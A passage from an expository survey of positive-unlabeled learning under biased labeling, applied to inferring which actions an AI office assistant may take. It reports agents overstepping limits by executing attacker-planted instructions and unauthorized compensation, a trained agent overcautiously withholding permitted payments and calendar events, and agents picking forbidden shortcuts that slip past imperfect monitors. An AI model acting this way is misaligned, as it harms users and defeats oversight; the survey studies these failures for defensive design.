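| Non-negative PU | 82.0% → 85.5% | 27% → 17% | 74.3% → 77.7% |
| Dist-PU | 81.6% → 87.1% | 29% → 17% | 73.5% → 72.6% |
| VPU | 84.9% → 86.4% | 10% → 16% | 77.0% → 77.7% |

In Case 1, the correction brought unbiased PU learning from well behind most other methods to within about one percentage point of the best result. It also cut the non-negative method's false acceptances by more than a third, as expected if the leftover pool had been pushing that method to accept too much. The correction didn't help Dist-PU in Case 2, where the results with and without it differ by less than the variation between runs. VPU became more accurate in Case 1 but accepted more negatives, so an office concerned mainly with false acceptances might prefer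 the uncorrected version.

In all of these tests, the researchers knew every label and hid some at random, so SCAR held. When SCAR fails, it distorts the performance measures as well as the training. In the earlier example, staff demonstrated 100 of 200 permitted calendar actions but only 50 of 400 permitted file actions. A rule that accepts every calendar action and blocks every file action would have a measured recall of 100/150, or 67%, but a true recall of 200/600, or 33%.

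## When some positives are more likely to be labeled than others

Staff who show an assistant its job are likely to favor the tasks they do most often. Suppose 400 of the office's 600 permitted actions are routine and 200 are rare, such as annual filings. Staff demonstrate each routine action with probability 0.35 and each rare one with probability 0.05. This again gives 150 demonstrations, 140 routine and 10 rare. The label frequency c is still 0.25, but SCAR no longer holds.

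Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, proposed a weaker assumption called "selected at random" (SAR). Under SAR, the chance that a positive gets a label, called the propensity e(x), may depend on its recorded features x but not on anything else. SAR therefore allows for staff skipping rare tasks if the log records which tasks are rare, but not for staff avoiding demonstrating emails about a lawsuit if the log leaves out what each email is about.

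### What the distortion does

When labeling is uneven, the density of labeled positives at x is the density of all positives at x multiplied by e(x)/c. Routine actions therefore appear among the demonstrations at 1.4 times their true share, and rare actions at 0.2 times theirs. Rare actions make up a third of what the office permits but 7% of what staff demonstrate.

*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves both this relation and the matching one for label scores:

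P(s = 1 | x) = e(x) × P(y = 1 | x).

A rare action that is certain to be permitted has a score of 0.05. Dividing by the average c of 0.25 gives 0.2, so the office rejects it. For routine actions, the same division gives an estimate that is too high. If the office permits only 40% of some kind of routine request, the score is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.56. The office then accepts these requests, even though it forbids most of them.

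The ranking is also wrong, because a routine request with a 20% chance of being permitted scores 0.07, higher than the rare action that is certain to be permitted.

An office that doesn't know c might estimate it from the group with the highest labeled share, as TIcE does. Here that group is the routine actions, so the estimate is 0.35. The estimated share of permitted actions is then 0.15/0.35, or 43% instead of 60%, and the rare action's estimated probability of being permitted drops to 0.14.

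### Why the data don't reveal the propensity

A score of 0.05 could come from an action that is certain to be permitted and has a propensity of 0.05, or from one with a 10% chance of being permitted and a propensity of 0.5. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, point out that even the extreme solution, in which the propensity is 1 everywhere and every unlabeled case is negative, fits the data perfectly. For the office, that would mean permitting only the actions staff have demonstrated.

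A purely positive region is enough to determine π under SCAR, but Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues proved in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that it is not enough to determine an arbitrary e(x). Irreducibility is not enough either. Determining e(x) requires a further assumption about how people choose what to label or how the classes are arranged.

### Weighting by a known propensity

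The office may know e(x) if it designed the labeling procedure. For example, a manager could randomly sample 35% of the routine actions and 5% of the rare ones from the log, then ask staff to demonstrate the permitted actions in the sample.

A demonstration with propensity e then stands for 1/e permitted actions, of which 1/e − 1 are still in the pool without a label. Bekker and colleagues count each demonstration as a positive with weight 1/e and add a negative copy with weight 1 − 1/e. That second weight is below zero, so the copy cancels the hidden positives that training would otherwise treat as negatives. In the notation of the last section, the loss is

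R = (1/n) × [Σ over labeled cases of (1/e)L₊ + (1 − 1/e)L₋, plus Σ over unlabeled cases of L₋].

The 140 routine demonstrations count as 140/0.35 = 400 permitted actions, and their negative copies remove the 260 unlabeled ones from the negatives. The 10 rare demonstrations count as 200, and their negative copies remove 190. Bekker and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed classifier. Using 0.25 for every demonstration would still give 600 permitted actions in total, but 560 would be routine and only 40 rare.

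The correction is noisy where labels are scarce. Each rare demonstration counts for 20 actions, so if chance had produced 7 of them instead of 10, the estimate would be 140 rare actions instead of 200. Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022), in *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption*, measured this cost in general. If the smallest propensity is m, the expected error above the lowest possible is at most a constant times

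√(d / (nm)),

where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of cases. They also proved a matching lower bound under a mild technical condition. With a minimum propensity of 0.05, the office needs five times as many cases for the same guarantee as it would with 0.25 throughout. The error shrinks faster if no case is close to a coin flip between the classes, but it still depends on nm.

Only errors in the propensities of positives bias the result. If the office wrongly believed that staff demonstrate rare actions 2% of the time, it would count 10 demonstrations as 500 permitted actions. Underestimating propensities therefore tends to cause false acceptances, and overestimating them tends to cause false rejections.

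Bekker and colleagues also warn against averaging the loss over the classifier's own predictions about the unlabeled cases. A classifier that permits everything predicts that every case is positive, so it again gets the best score, an expected loss of zero.

### Learning the propensity and the classifier together

When nobody knows e(x), one option is to assume it depends on only a few known features. If staff choose what to demonstrate only by whether a task is routine or rare, SCAR holds within each of those groups, and the office can estimate c separately in each. This requires a purely positive region and enough data in every group. Four yes-or-no features make 16 groups, with an average of about nine demonstrations each.

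SAR-EM, the method that Bekker and colleagues tested, avoids splitting the data by training two models in turn:

1. Given a classifier's probability f that a case is positive and a propensity estimate e, calculate the chance that an unlabeled case is positive, f(1 − e)/(1 − fe).
2. Retrain the classifier with those chances as weights, as in Elkan and Noto's weighting method.
3. Retrain the propensity model to predict labels, weighting each case by its chance of being positive.
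4. Repeat until both models settle.

Suppose the classifier gives two unlabeled actions, one routine and one rare, a 50% chance each of being permitted. Taking the missing label into account lowers the chance to 39% for the routine action but only to 49% for the rare one, because staff would often have demonstrated the routine action if it were permitted.

In tests on eight datasets, with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, SAR-EM ranked cases significantly better than methods that assumed SCAR. The mean squared error of its propensity estimates was below 0.1 on all but one dataset. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.09, but many of the errors were close to zero. The researchers also specified for SAR-EM which features affected labeling, which they knew because they had added those features themselves.

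Treating every unlabeled case as negative sometimes beat the SCAR methods. The SCAR methods try to accept the right share of cases, so if they choose the wrong region, they make both false acceptances and false rejections. Treating unlabeled cases as negative leads mostly to false rejections, so an office worried about false acceptances might reasonably prefer it to a SCAR correction that doesn't fit its data.

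### When ambiguous positives get fewer labels

*Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling* (2018) uses the probabilistic gap, which is the probability that a case is positive minus the probability that it is negative. It assumes that the propensity rises with this gap, so positives that resemble negatives are labeled less often. For instance, an annotator may well miss a blurred object in the background of a photograph.

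Label scores then rank cases correctly even though SCAR fails. Bekker and Davis also describe using these scores to find some reliable negatives, by choosing the unlabeled cases that score below every labeled one.

The order alone doesn't determine the probabilities. If the highest score is 1, a score of 0.09 could mean a 30% chance of being positive and a propensity of 0.3, or a 55% chance and a propensity of 0.16. Gerych and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity is proportional to the probability of being positive:

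e(x) = k × P(y = 1 | x), and so P(s = 1 | x) = k × P(y = 1 | x)².

If some cases are certain to be positive, k is the highest score. The probability that any other case is positive is the square root of the ratio of its score to k. For the office, k is 0.35, so the annual filing, a rare action with a score of 0.05, gets a probability of √(0.05/0.35), or 38%. The office still rejects it, because staff skipped it for its rarity rather than out of doubt.

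Their other method assumes that the classes are separable, meaning that an action's features fully determine whether it is permitted. A permitted action's score then equals its propensity, and any action with a true score above zero is permitted. This method classifies the annual filing correctly if the office can tell a score of 0.05 from zero.

Gerych and colleagues tested both methods with two labeling schemes. In one, the propensities were arbitrary and the classes hardly overlapped. In the other, the propensities were proportional to the probability of being positive, and the researchers made the classes overlap by about 30%. The table gives the error rates of classifiers trained with each method's propensities.

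| Dataset | Arbitrary propensity: separable method | Arbitrary propensity: gap method | Proportional propensity: separable method | Proportional propensity: gap method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU 2 | 4% | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Adult | 35% | 40% | 75% | 25% |
| Bank | 6% | 22% | 38% | 30% |
| Digits | 21% | 33% | 51% | 27% |

Each method did better where its own assumption held. On the Adult dataset, the separable method went from being the better choice to doing much worse than random guessing, and this change would not necessarily have been detectable from the positive and unlabeled data.

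### Splitting the positives into groups

Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, look for groups in the labeled positives instead of asking the user to name the features that affect labeling. They use "not at random" for any departure from SCAR. PULSNAR first trains a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled cases, then clusters the labeled positives on the classifier's most important features. It assumes that SCAR holds within each cluster, estimates how much of the pool resembles that cluster, and adds up the estimates.

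The office's leftover pool of 850 actions contains 260 permitted routine actions and 190 permitted rare ones. If these groups are distinct from each other and from the forbidden actions, estimating each group's share of the pool separately gives 31% and 22%, which add up to the correct 53%. A single estimate from all 150 demonstrations would be 33%, because routine actions are heavily overrepresented among them.

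In a synthetic test, the labeled sample had 400 positives from each of five subclasses, while the subclasses' shares of the hidden positives ranged from 3% to 52%. Only PULSNAR's estimates came close to the true share of positives at every level tested, from 1% to 50%. The same was true on six real datasets in which Kumar and Lambert made the subclass proportions uneven.

The method works only if the clusters are distinct. If it split one uniform group into two identical clusters, each estimate would count the same hidden positives and the total would be twice the true share. Its rule for choosing the number of clusters always returns at least two, so the user must know beforehand whether SCAR holds. The method also assumes that every hidden positive resembles some labeled one, so no cluster can represent a kind of action that staff never demonstrate.

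### Adding weights to neural-network methods

*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds propensity weights to methods such as non-negative PU learning and Dist-PU. It assumes the class prior π is known. Each demonstration's weight is 1/e, where e is its estimated propensity, divided by the sum of 1/e over all demonstrations, so the weights sum to 1. If every estimated propensity is half its true value, the weights are the same as they would be with the true values.

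PUe estimates propensities with a network trained to separate labeled from unlabeled cases, plus a penalty that keeps the sum of its outputs close to the number of labels. Such a network tends toward the label score, which equals the propensity e(x) only where every case is positive. Suppose the office permits a kind of request 20% of the time, and the propensity is 0.25. The label score is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so before normalization each demonstration gets a weight of 20 instead of 4, and ambiguous actions would count for too much.

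The tests used even digits from MNIST and vehicles from CIFAR-10 as positives, with very uneven labeling. For example, 72% of the labeled vehicles came from one of four types and 3% from another. The third dataset consisted of images for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and the probability that a given positive would be labeled was unknown.

| Dataset and method | No weights | Estimated propensities | True propensities |
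|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, non-negative PU | 87.8% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| MNIST, Dist-PU | 89.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, non-negative PU | 82.5% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Dist-PU | 84.5% | 87.0% | 86.2% |
| Alzheimer's, non-negative PU | 69.2% | 69.4% | – |
| Alzheimer's, Dist-PU | 69.7% | 70.5% | – |

Weighting improved accuracy least on the medical images, the only data whose labeling the researchers hadn't designed. The reported precision and recall imply that it cut non-negative PU's false acceptance rate on MNIST from about 18% to 10%. They also imply that Dist-PU's rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 13%, and that its accuracy improved because it made fewer false rejections.

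When 86% of the labels came from one vehicle type and only 2% from another, the gain for Dist-PU fell from 2.5 percentage points to 1.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to vehicle types with so few labels that their estimated propensities were close to zero.

### Testing whether SCAR holds

Allowing for uneven labeling when there is none can reduce accuracy. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, compared a SCAR method with a SAR method on data that satisfied SCAR. On a sample of CIFAR-10, the SCAR method was 81.0% accurate and the SAR method 71.8%, though the SAR method did slightly better on two of the seven datasets. They propose testing the assumption first:

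1. Train a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled cases. Add the highest-scoring unlabeled cases to the labeled ones until the set is as large as the expected number of positives.
2. Measure how much the features of the labeled cases differ from those of the whole set.
3. Give artificial labels to members of the set at random, each with probability c, and measure the difference again. Repeat this several hundred times.
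4. Reject SCAR if fewer than 5% of the artificial differences are at least as large as the real one.

If π is 0.6 and the classifier ranks permitted actions above forbidden ones, the office's set contains all 600 permitted actions, two thirds of them routine. If the labels were random, the share of labeled actions that are routine would almost always be between 55% and 80%. The actual share is 93%, so the test rejects SCAR.

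The test takes π as given, however, and the usual estimators of π assume SCAR. Suppose the office uses the biased estimate of 43%. The set then has 429 members, and since routine actions have the highest scores, it contains all 400 of those and only 29 rare ones. Routine actions make up 93% of both the set and the demonstrations, so the test does not detect the violation of SCAR that biased the estimate. Teisseyre and colleagues report that when the estimate of π is too high, the set includes many negatives and the test often rejects SCAR when it holds.

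The recommended test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which sums the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions over all features. The test kept false alarms within the intended 5% on all seven real datasets. When the propensity depended on a single feature, it detected a mild violation in 24% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset. On some data, it was much weaker when the propensity followed the direction that separates the classes. On one dataset, it detected a mild violation of this kind in 6% of trials, about the rate of false alarms, and a stronger one in 30%. Passing the test is therefore not good evidence that staff chose their demonstrations at random.

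### How many demonstrations thin coverage costs

If some hypothesis classifies every case correctly, the office can learn without estimating propensities at all. It can use the earlier rule of accepting every demonstration and as few unlabeled cases as possible. What matters is the coverage ratio r, the lowest value of

(share of a set among demonstrations) / (share of that set among permitted actions)

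over the sets on which two hypotheses can disagree. In the routine-and-rare example, r is at least 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. A hypothesis that wrongly rejects 5% of permitted actions therefore rejects at least 1% of demonstrations, and enough demonstrations will eliminate it.

*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* proves that the number of demonstrations needed grows as d/(rε), ignoring logarithms, and that no learner can do much better in general. The number of unlabeled cases needed is the same as under SCAR. With r = 0.2, the office needs about five times as many demonstrations as under SCAR.

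This also weakens the inference about posting to the company's website. If posting makes up 5% of permitted actions but only 1% of demonstrations, the chance that none of 150 demonstrations includes it is 22%, compared with 0.05% under SCAR. If staff never demonstrate posting, r is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

The problem becomes much harder when some demonstrations show actions that never come up in the office's own work, perhaps because they come from another company. The correct rule for this office may reject those actions, since rejecting them doesn't affect its work. A learner that considers only rules that accept every demonstration can then exclude the correct one.

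The paper's remedy is to divide the feature space into small boxes, discard any demonstration whose box contains no unlabeled case, and apply the usual rule to the rest. This requires a gap between permitted and forbidden cases and enough unlabeled data to cover the boxes that matter. The number of those boxes can grow exponentially with the number of features.

In the worst case, the number of examples needed unavoidably grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and permitted and forbidden cases are always at least 0.2 apart. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the lower bound on the total number of demonstrations and unlabeled cases is about 5,300 with ten features and about 41 million with twenty. This bound holds even when the hypothesis class has VC dimension 1, at least half of all cases are positive, and the coverage ratio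 is ½.

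## Treating demonstrations as examples of permitted actions

The office described so far had a ready-made list of 1,000 actions, each either permitted or forbidden. A real office would first have to decide what counts as one example, and that decision limits which rules a classifier can learn.

### What the parts stand for

An example could be a single action, an action with what led up to it, or an agent's whole run from request to result. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) gives two typical rules. An airline assistant may cancel a reservation only after the customer confirms, and a banking assistant may send money only to a recipient the account holder named. The call that cancels the reservation is the same whether or not the customer confirmed, so a classifier can learn the first rule only if its examples include the conversation.

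If each example is a whole run, it includes all the context, but a single label covers every step. A forbidden run may consist of nineteen permitted steps and one forbidden step, and the label doesn't show which step is forbidden.

At least two groups have framed problems of this kind as PU learning, using different units. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) uses human demonstrations to infer what a robot must avoid. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for false alarms among the runs that safety monitors flag.

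| | Robot constraints | Agent alarms | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | One state and action | A whole run | An action with its context |
| Labeled positive | Every step of a demonstration | A run verified as safe that raised no alarm | A demonstrated action |
| Unlabeled pool | Steps from the robot's own high-reward attempts | Runs that raised an alarm | Logged or proposed actions |
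| π | Share of those steps that are allowed | Share of alarms that are false | Share of the pool that the office permits |
| e(x) | Chance that a demonstration includes an allowed step | Zero for any safe run that raises an alarm | Chance that staff show a permitted action |

The first three rows for robots and alarms come from the two papers. The rest is inference.

For the office, π depends on both the rules and the source of the pool. In a log of ordinary work, 60% of the actions might be permitted. The share could be much lower in a pool of the agent's own proposals, and it could change with each new version of the agent even if the rules stay the same.

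### Useful actions and permitted ones

People demonstrate actions that get the job done. If staff may send a report as an attachment or as a link, and everyone prefers links, the demonstrations contain only links. The SCAR assumption would hold only if staff picked at random from everything they are allowed to do, including pointless and roundabout options, and nobody does that when showing an assistant its job.

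Peng and Billard reject the assumption for a similar reason. In their setting, SCAR requires the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts to be distributed similarly across the allowed region, which they say "could be unrealistic". They instead use a two-step method that treats steps far from the nearest demonstrated ones as reliable negatives. The user sets the distance threshold, and at a threshold of zero, almost every undemonstrated step becomes a negative.

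Alarm data from Yan and colleagues show how much the mismatch can matter. They tested four combinations of monitor and benchmark, with 40 verified safe runs for each, and 239 of the 510 alarms were false. A reviewer who checks 27 alarms would find about 13 false ones, whether picking at random or using a ranking from non-negative PU learning. Ranking with NcPU, which nearly matched training with full labels on CIFAR-10, raises the number to about 15. A method that Yan and colleagues designed for this mismatch raises it to about 23.

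That is a real improvement, but about four of the 27 runs ranked safest were still unsafe. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, only 94 of the roughly 200 top-ranked runs were safe. Yan and colleagues use the ranking only to decide what a person reviews first, and they warn that a high rank doesn't guarantee that a run is safe.

### Permitted actions that nobody shows

Propensity weighting can correct for actions that are rarely demonstrated, but an action with a propensity of zero has no demonstrations to weight. If staff never demonstrate refunds, an office that permits refunds and one that forbids them produce the same demonstrations and can produce the same pool, so no reweighting of these data can distinguish the two offices.

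In Yu's experiment, an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, carried out tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. A program compiled from a written policy checked every tool call. Yu then used a pool of the model's runs to train it to prefer compliant, successful runs over runs that broke the policy. None of the compliant runs in the pool used the bank's payment tool legitimately. On new tasks, the trained model's permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. In the travel tasks, it also stopped creating calendar events, although the pool contained 25 legitimate examples, and it no longer completed any task that required a calendar event.

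This training changed the agent itself and used confirmed negatives, so it wasn't PU learning. But as one would expect, the gap in the positives led the agent to withhold permitted actions.

Rare actions pose a milder version of the same problem. If a type of filing makes up 0.1% of permitted cases, even 150 demonstrations chosen at random would still miss it 86% of the time, so its absence is almost no evidence that the office forbids it.

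Researchers have worked for years on inferring permissions from examples in access control, the software that decides which employee may open which file. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) describes programs that infer access rules from existing permissions or from logs of past requests. If most students at a university have requested and received access to a computer room, the inferred rule should admit all students. When the log shows that nobody uses a permission, the program can flag it for an administrator, who decides whether anyone needs it.

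Someone has to choose a default for actions with no evidence either way. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) suggests prohibitive closure, which forbids them, for acts like sharing certain user information, and permissive closure, which allows them, for acts like walking or sitting. By that reasoning, an office might let an agent search its calendar in unfamiliar ways but not send files in unfamiliar ways. The office would base this choice on how much harm a mistake could do, which the demonstrations don't record.

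### Mistakes in the demonstrations

So far we have assumed that every demonstrated action was permitted, as Peng and Billard do explicitly. This assumption is doubtful when the demonstrations are past runs that achieved their goal, which are tempting to use because they are plentiful.

In Yu's training data, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a call that the policy checker would refuse. The checker was arguably at fault in 26 of these, where it refused what the user had asked for. In the other 45, about 8% of the successes, the agent finished its task but also carried out an action an attacker had planted. Other audits found violations more often. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, that had perfect scores, and found at least one procedural violation in 48. Some violations were trivial for safety, such as writing to the user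 and calling a tool in the same message. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviewed 32 airline runs by GPT-5 that had received full marks but had been flagged by an automated judge, and confirmed the judge's finding in 30. In some of them, the agent had offered compensation without authority.

Longer runs are less likely to contain only permitted steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being forbidden, a 20-step run has about an 18% chance of including at least one forbidden step.

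A learner that must accept every demonstration will treat any mistake in the demonstrations as permitted. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes the same problem in inferring rules from observed behavior. In its basic method, a single violation permanently removes an obligation from the list of candidates. The remedy is to count how often the behavior fits each candidate rule and how often it doesn't, and to keep the rules that pass a threshold. This handles occasional mistakes, but it wouldn't help if staff habitually shared passwords, because the demonstrations would then support that forbidden action more strongly than many permitted ones.

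Removing forbidden examples from the positives may also help less than one would hope. Before training, 37.2% of Yu's test runs violated the policy. Training on successful runs lowered this to 30.8%, and removing the violating runs from that training set lowered it only to 28.8%. Most of the reduction came from adding violating runs as negatives, which brought the rate down to 10.3%, whereas adding negatives that had failed without violating the policy left it at 31.9%. The same checker chose the negatives and measured the result, so the test somewhat favors that approach.

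### Context that the features omit

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) gives the example of a robot that may handle all of Blake's possessions except a favorite pencil. If the robot's features record an object's owner and type but not which pencil is the favorite, no classifier can learn the exception. The policy checker in Yu's experiment avoids a similar problem by keeping the user's text separate from tool output, so it can allow an email to a recipient named in the user's request but not to one named only in a web page.

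Without such a feature, permitted and forbidden emails look the same, so a classifier can at best estimate what share of them the office permits. Suppose that share is 97% in ordinary work. That estimate no longer holds when an attacker plants an instruction, because the attacker chooses which email the agent sends and will choose from the forbidden 3%. This conclusion is an inference, but it applies to any probability that averages over a feature someone else can control.

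### From a probability to a decision

Suppose, despite all this, that the office has a good estimate of the probability p that an action is permitted. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the rule for using it: choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. If a false rejection costs 1 and a false acceptance costs 19, permitting the action has an expected cost of 19(1 − p) and blocking it has an expected cost of p. Permitting is cheaper when

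19(1 − p) < p, or p > 0.95.

An action that is probably permitted should therefore often be blocked. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The losses from a wrong decision can differ between actions. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% when it approves a legitimate one. When it refuses a payment, it gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment only if the chance that it is legitimate is above 85%, and a $1,000 payment only if that chance is above 96%. An office could likewise set a lower threshold for booking a room than for sending a file outside the company.

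When the threshold is high, a small error in the label frequency c can change the decision. If an action has a score of 0.20 and c is 0.25, the probability that the action is permitted is 0.8, and the office should block it. If the office wrongly believes that c is 0.20, it will calculate a probability of 1 and permit the action. At the true probability of 0.8, the expected loss is 3.8 for permitting the action and 0.8 for blocking it.

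With labels on 15% of the pool, estimating c as 0.20 means estimating π as 0.75 instead of 0.6. Any estimate of π above about 0.71 would change the decision. Errors of that size are common, as the tests on dogs against cats showed.

### When the agent searches

An expected cost per action treats actions as if they arrived one at a time from some fixed source. An agent that plans may consider many alternatives and discard those that the classifier blocks. If each forbidden alternative independently has a 1% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

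1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 10 alternatives it is about 10%, and with 500 it is above 99%. To keep it below 5% for 100 alternatives, the false acceptance rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

This result is calculated, not measured, and it depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the 100 alternatives are minor variations on one plan, the classifier may accept or reject them all together, and the chance stays near 1%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to choose among many generated answers with an imperfect checker, includes correlated errors in its model for a similar reason.

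Whether an agent takes a forbidden action that the classifier accepts depends on what the agent is looking for. Peng and Billard treat any attempt that scores clearly higher than the demonstration as potentially unsafe, because the agent may have gone somewhere forbidden to get the higher score. If forbidden shortcuts tend to score higher, an agent that picks the best-scoring accepted plan will tend to pick forbidden plans that the classifier wrongly accepted.

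Code generation offers some evidence that repeated attempts can make results worse. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), models wrote programs until one passed a set of tests, and programs that passed but had hidden bugs were penalized. The best number of attempts was finite and often very low, even when computation was free. Models solved the easy problems within a few tries, and on the remaining problems a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

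The mix of proposals matters as well as their number. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, uses Bayes' rule to calculate how many accepted answers are bad. If a classifier accepts every permitted action and 1% of forbidden ones, the forbidden share of what it accepts is

0.01(1 − π) / (π + 0.01(1 − π)).

This is 0.7% when π is 0.6, 16% when π is 0.05, and 50% when π is 0.01. An agent that can't do its task by permitted means would be near the 50% end of that range.

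The probabilities also go out of date. Elkan derives a correction for when the share of positives changes but nothing else does. An action with a 95% chance of being permitted in a pool where π is 0.6 has a 76% chance in one where π is 0.2. The office could apply this correction if it knew the new π, but it would have to estimate π again each time the agent's behavior changed.

### Asking instead of guessing

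A classifier doesn't have to decide every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states a rule from 1970, due to Chow, for a classifier that may abstain at a fixed cost. It decides only when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of abstaining. Extending this to the office's unequal costs, let q be the cost of asking a person. Asking is cheapest when

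q < p < 1 − q/19.

If q is 0.25, the office should block actions with a probability below 0.25, permit those above 0.987, and ask about the rest, including the action with a probability of 0.8. The option of asking raises the threshold for permitting from 0.95 to 0.987 because blocking is no longer the only alternative to permitting.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies to cases where the classes overlap or where the model can't represent the true rule, sometimes because a feature is missing. Novelty rejection applies to cases unlike anything in the training data. With PU data, ambiguity is hard to recognize, because a low label score may just mean that staff seldom show the action. Novelty is easier to measure, but novelty rejection won't catch a forbidden email that looks ordinary.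 And if the office has the wrong value for c, the action with a score of 0.20 appears certain to be permitted, so nobody is asked about it.

Answering questions also takes people's time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents that found users often have to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions by a language model. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tries to reduce this burden by predicting a user's answers from their own past decisions and those of similar users. It uses predictions based on other users only when they are highly confident, because including the rest reduced accuracy. The past decisions include refusals as well as approvals, so they supply the negative examples that demonstrations lack.

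Whether an agent can safely ask less over time depends on how well answers carry over to new situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in a setting where one mistake may be irreparable. They measure success as the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe per step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

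They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Both the rate of asking and the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor shrink toward zero if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a learnable class and what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. The second condition is hard to meet for permissions, because changing one recipient can make a safe email harmful. There would have to be a way of describing the situation that places those two emails far apart.

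### How many questions it takes

The 2026 theory of active PU learning gives bounds on the number of questions for a more limited kind of help. In the coin-flip model of Mansouri and colleagues, nobody ever answers "no", and a request about a permitted action gets a reply with probability ω. If π is known, the number of requests needed is at most a constant times

ln(1/ε) × θ² × (d ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ω.

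Here ε is the allowed error, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how widely a set of similar rules can disagree. Each set contains all the rules that differ from a given rule on at most a share r of cases. The share of cases on which at least two of them disagree is divided by r, and θ is the largest possible value of this ratio.

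For a single limit, such as "attachments up to some size", θ is 2, because the limit can move by r in either direction. Cutting the error from 5% to 0.5% then less than doubles the number of requests. But suppose the office forbids at most one of 1,000 equally common kinds of action. Each possible rule differs from "permit everything" on at most 0.1% of cases, yet every case is forbidden by one rule and permitted by the others, so θ is 1,000 and θ² is a million. The bound is then useless, which fits the earlier finding that membership queries don't help much with a single unknown prohibition.

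If π is unknown, the bound gains a second term,

θ × (d ln(θ/π) + ln(1/δ)) / (π²ω),

which doesn't depend on ε but becomes large when few of the agent's proposals are permitted.

The corresponding bound for ordinary active learning, where every question gets a yes or a no, has θ in place of θ²/ω. If θ = 2 and the office manager replies to a quarter of the requests about permitted actions, the PU bound is eight times as large. Mansouri and colleagues don't know whether the extra factor of θ is unavoidable. If the manager can answer "no", they should do so, because staying silent about forbidden actions slows learning and leaves the assistant without confirmed negatives.

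These bounds assume that some rule in the class is exactly right and that replies are random among permitted actions. A manager who ignores tedious requests would violate the second assumption, just as staff who skip tedious demonstrations violate SCAR. The theory also assumes that no case occurs twice, but office work is repetitive. Mansouri and colleagues point out that the learner may be unable to learn more about a common action that gets no reply. They suggest letting the learner decline to classify such cases, which in an office would mean leaving them to a person.

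## Inferring forbidden states from expert demonstrations

Robotics researchers also use what the demonstrator was trying to achieve as evidence. Suppose staff file expense claims through an online form that takes ten minutes, although emailing the accounts department would take two. If they want to save time and know that they could send an email, their use of the form suggests that the office forbids emailing claims.

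### What an unused shortcut implies

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method for robots based on this idea. A state describes the robot's situation, such as its position, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The user must know how the robot moves and what quantity the expert tries to minimize, such as the trajectory's length. If the expert took the allowed trajectory with the lowest value, every trajectory with a lower value between the same start and goal must pass through a forbidden state. The method samples these lower-value trajectories, then looks for sets of forbidden states that would rule out all of them without ruling out any demonstration.

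In one test, the expert took the shortest allowed paths around a U-shaped obstacle on a grid of 25 cells. Any combination of cells could be forbidden, so there were about 33.6 million possible obstacles. Four demonstrations alone reduced these to 256, and adding the shorter paths that the expert avoided left three.

If a trajectory scores better than the demonstration on the expert's objective but passes through several new states, we can infer only that at least one of them is forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore also alter short pieces of a demonstration. If the altered path scores better and differs in a single state, that state must be forbidden. But if the expert moved in a straight line, no shorter path exists, and the method can't be used to tell whether the states on either side are forbidden.

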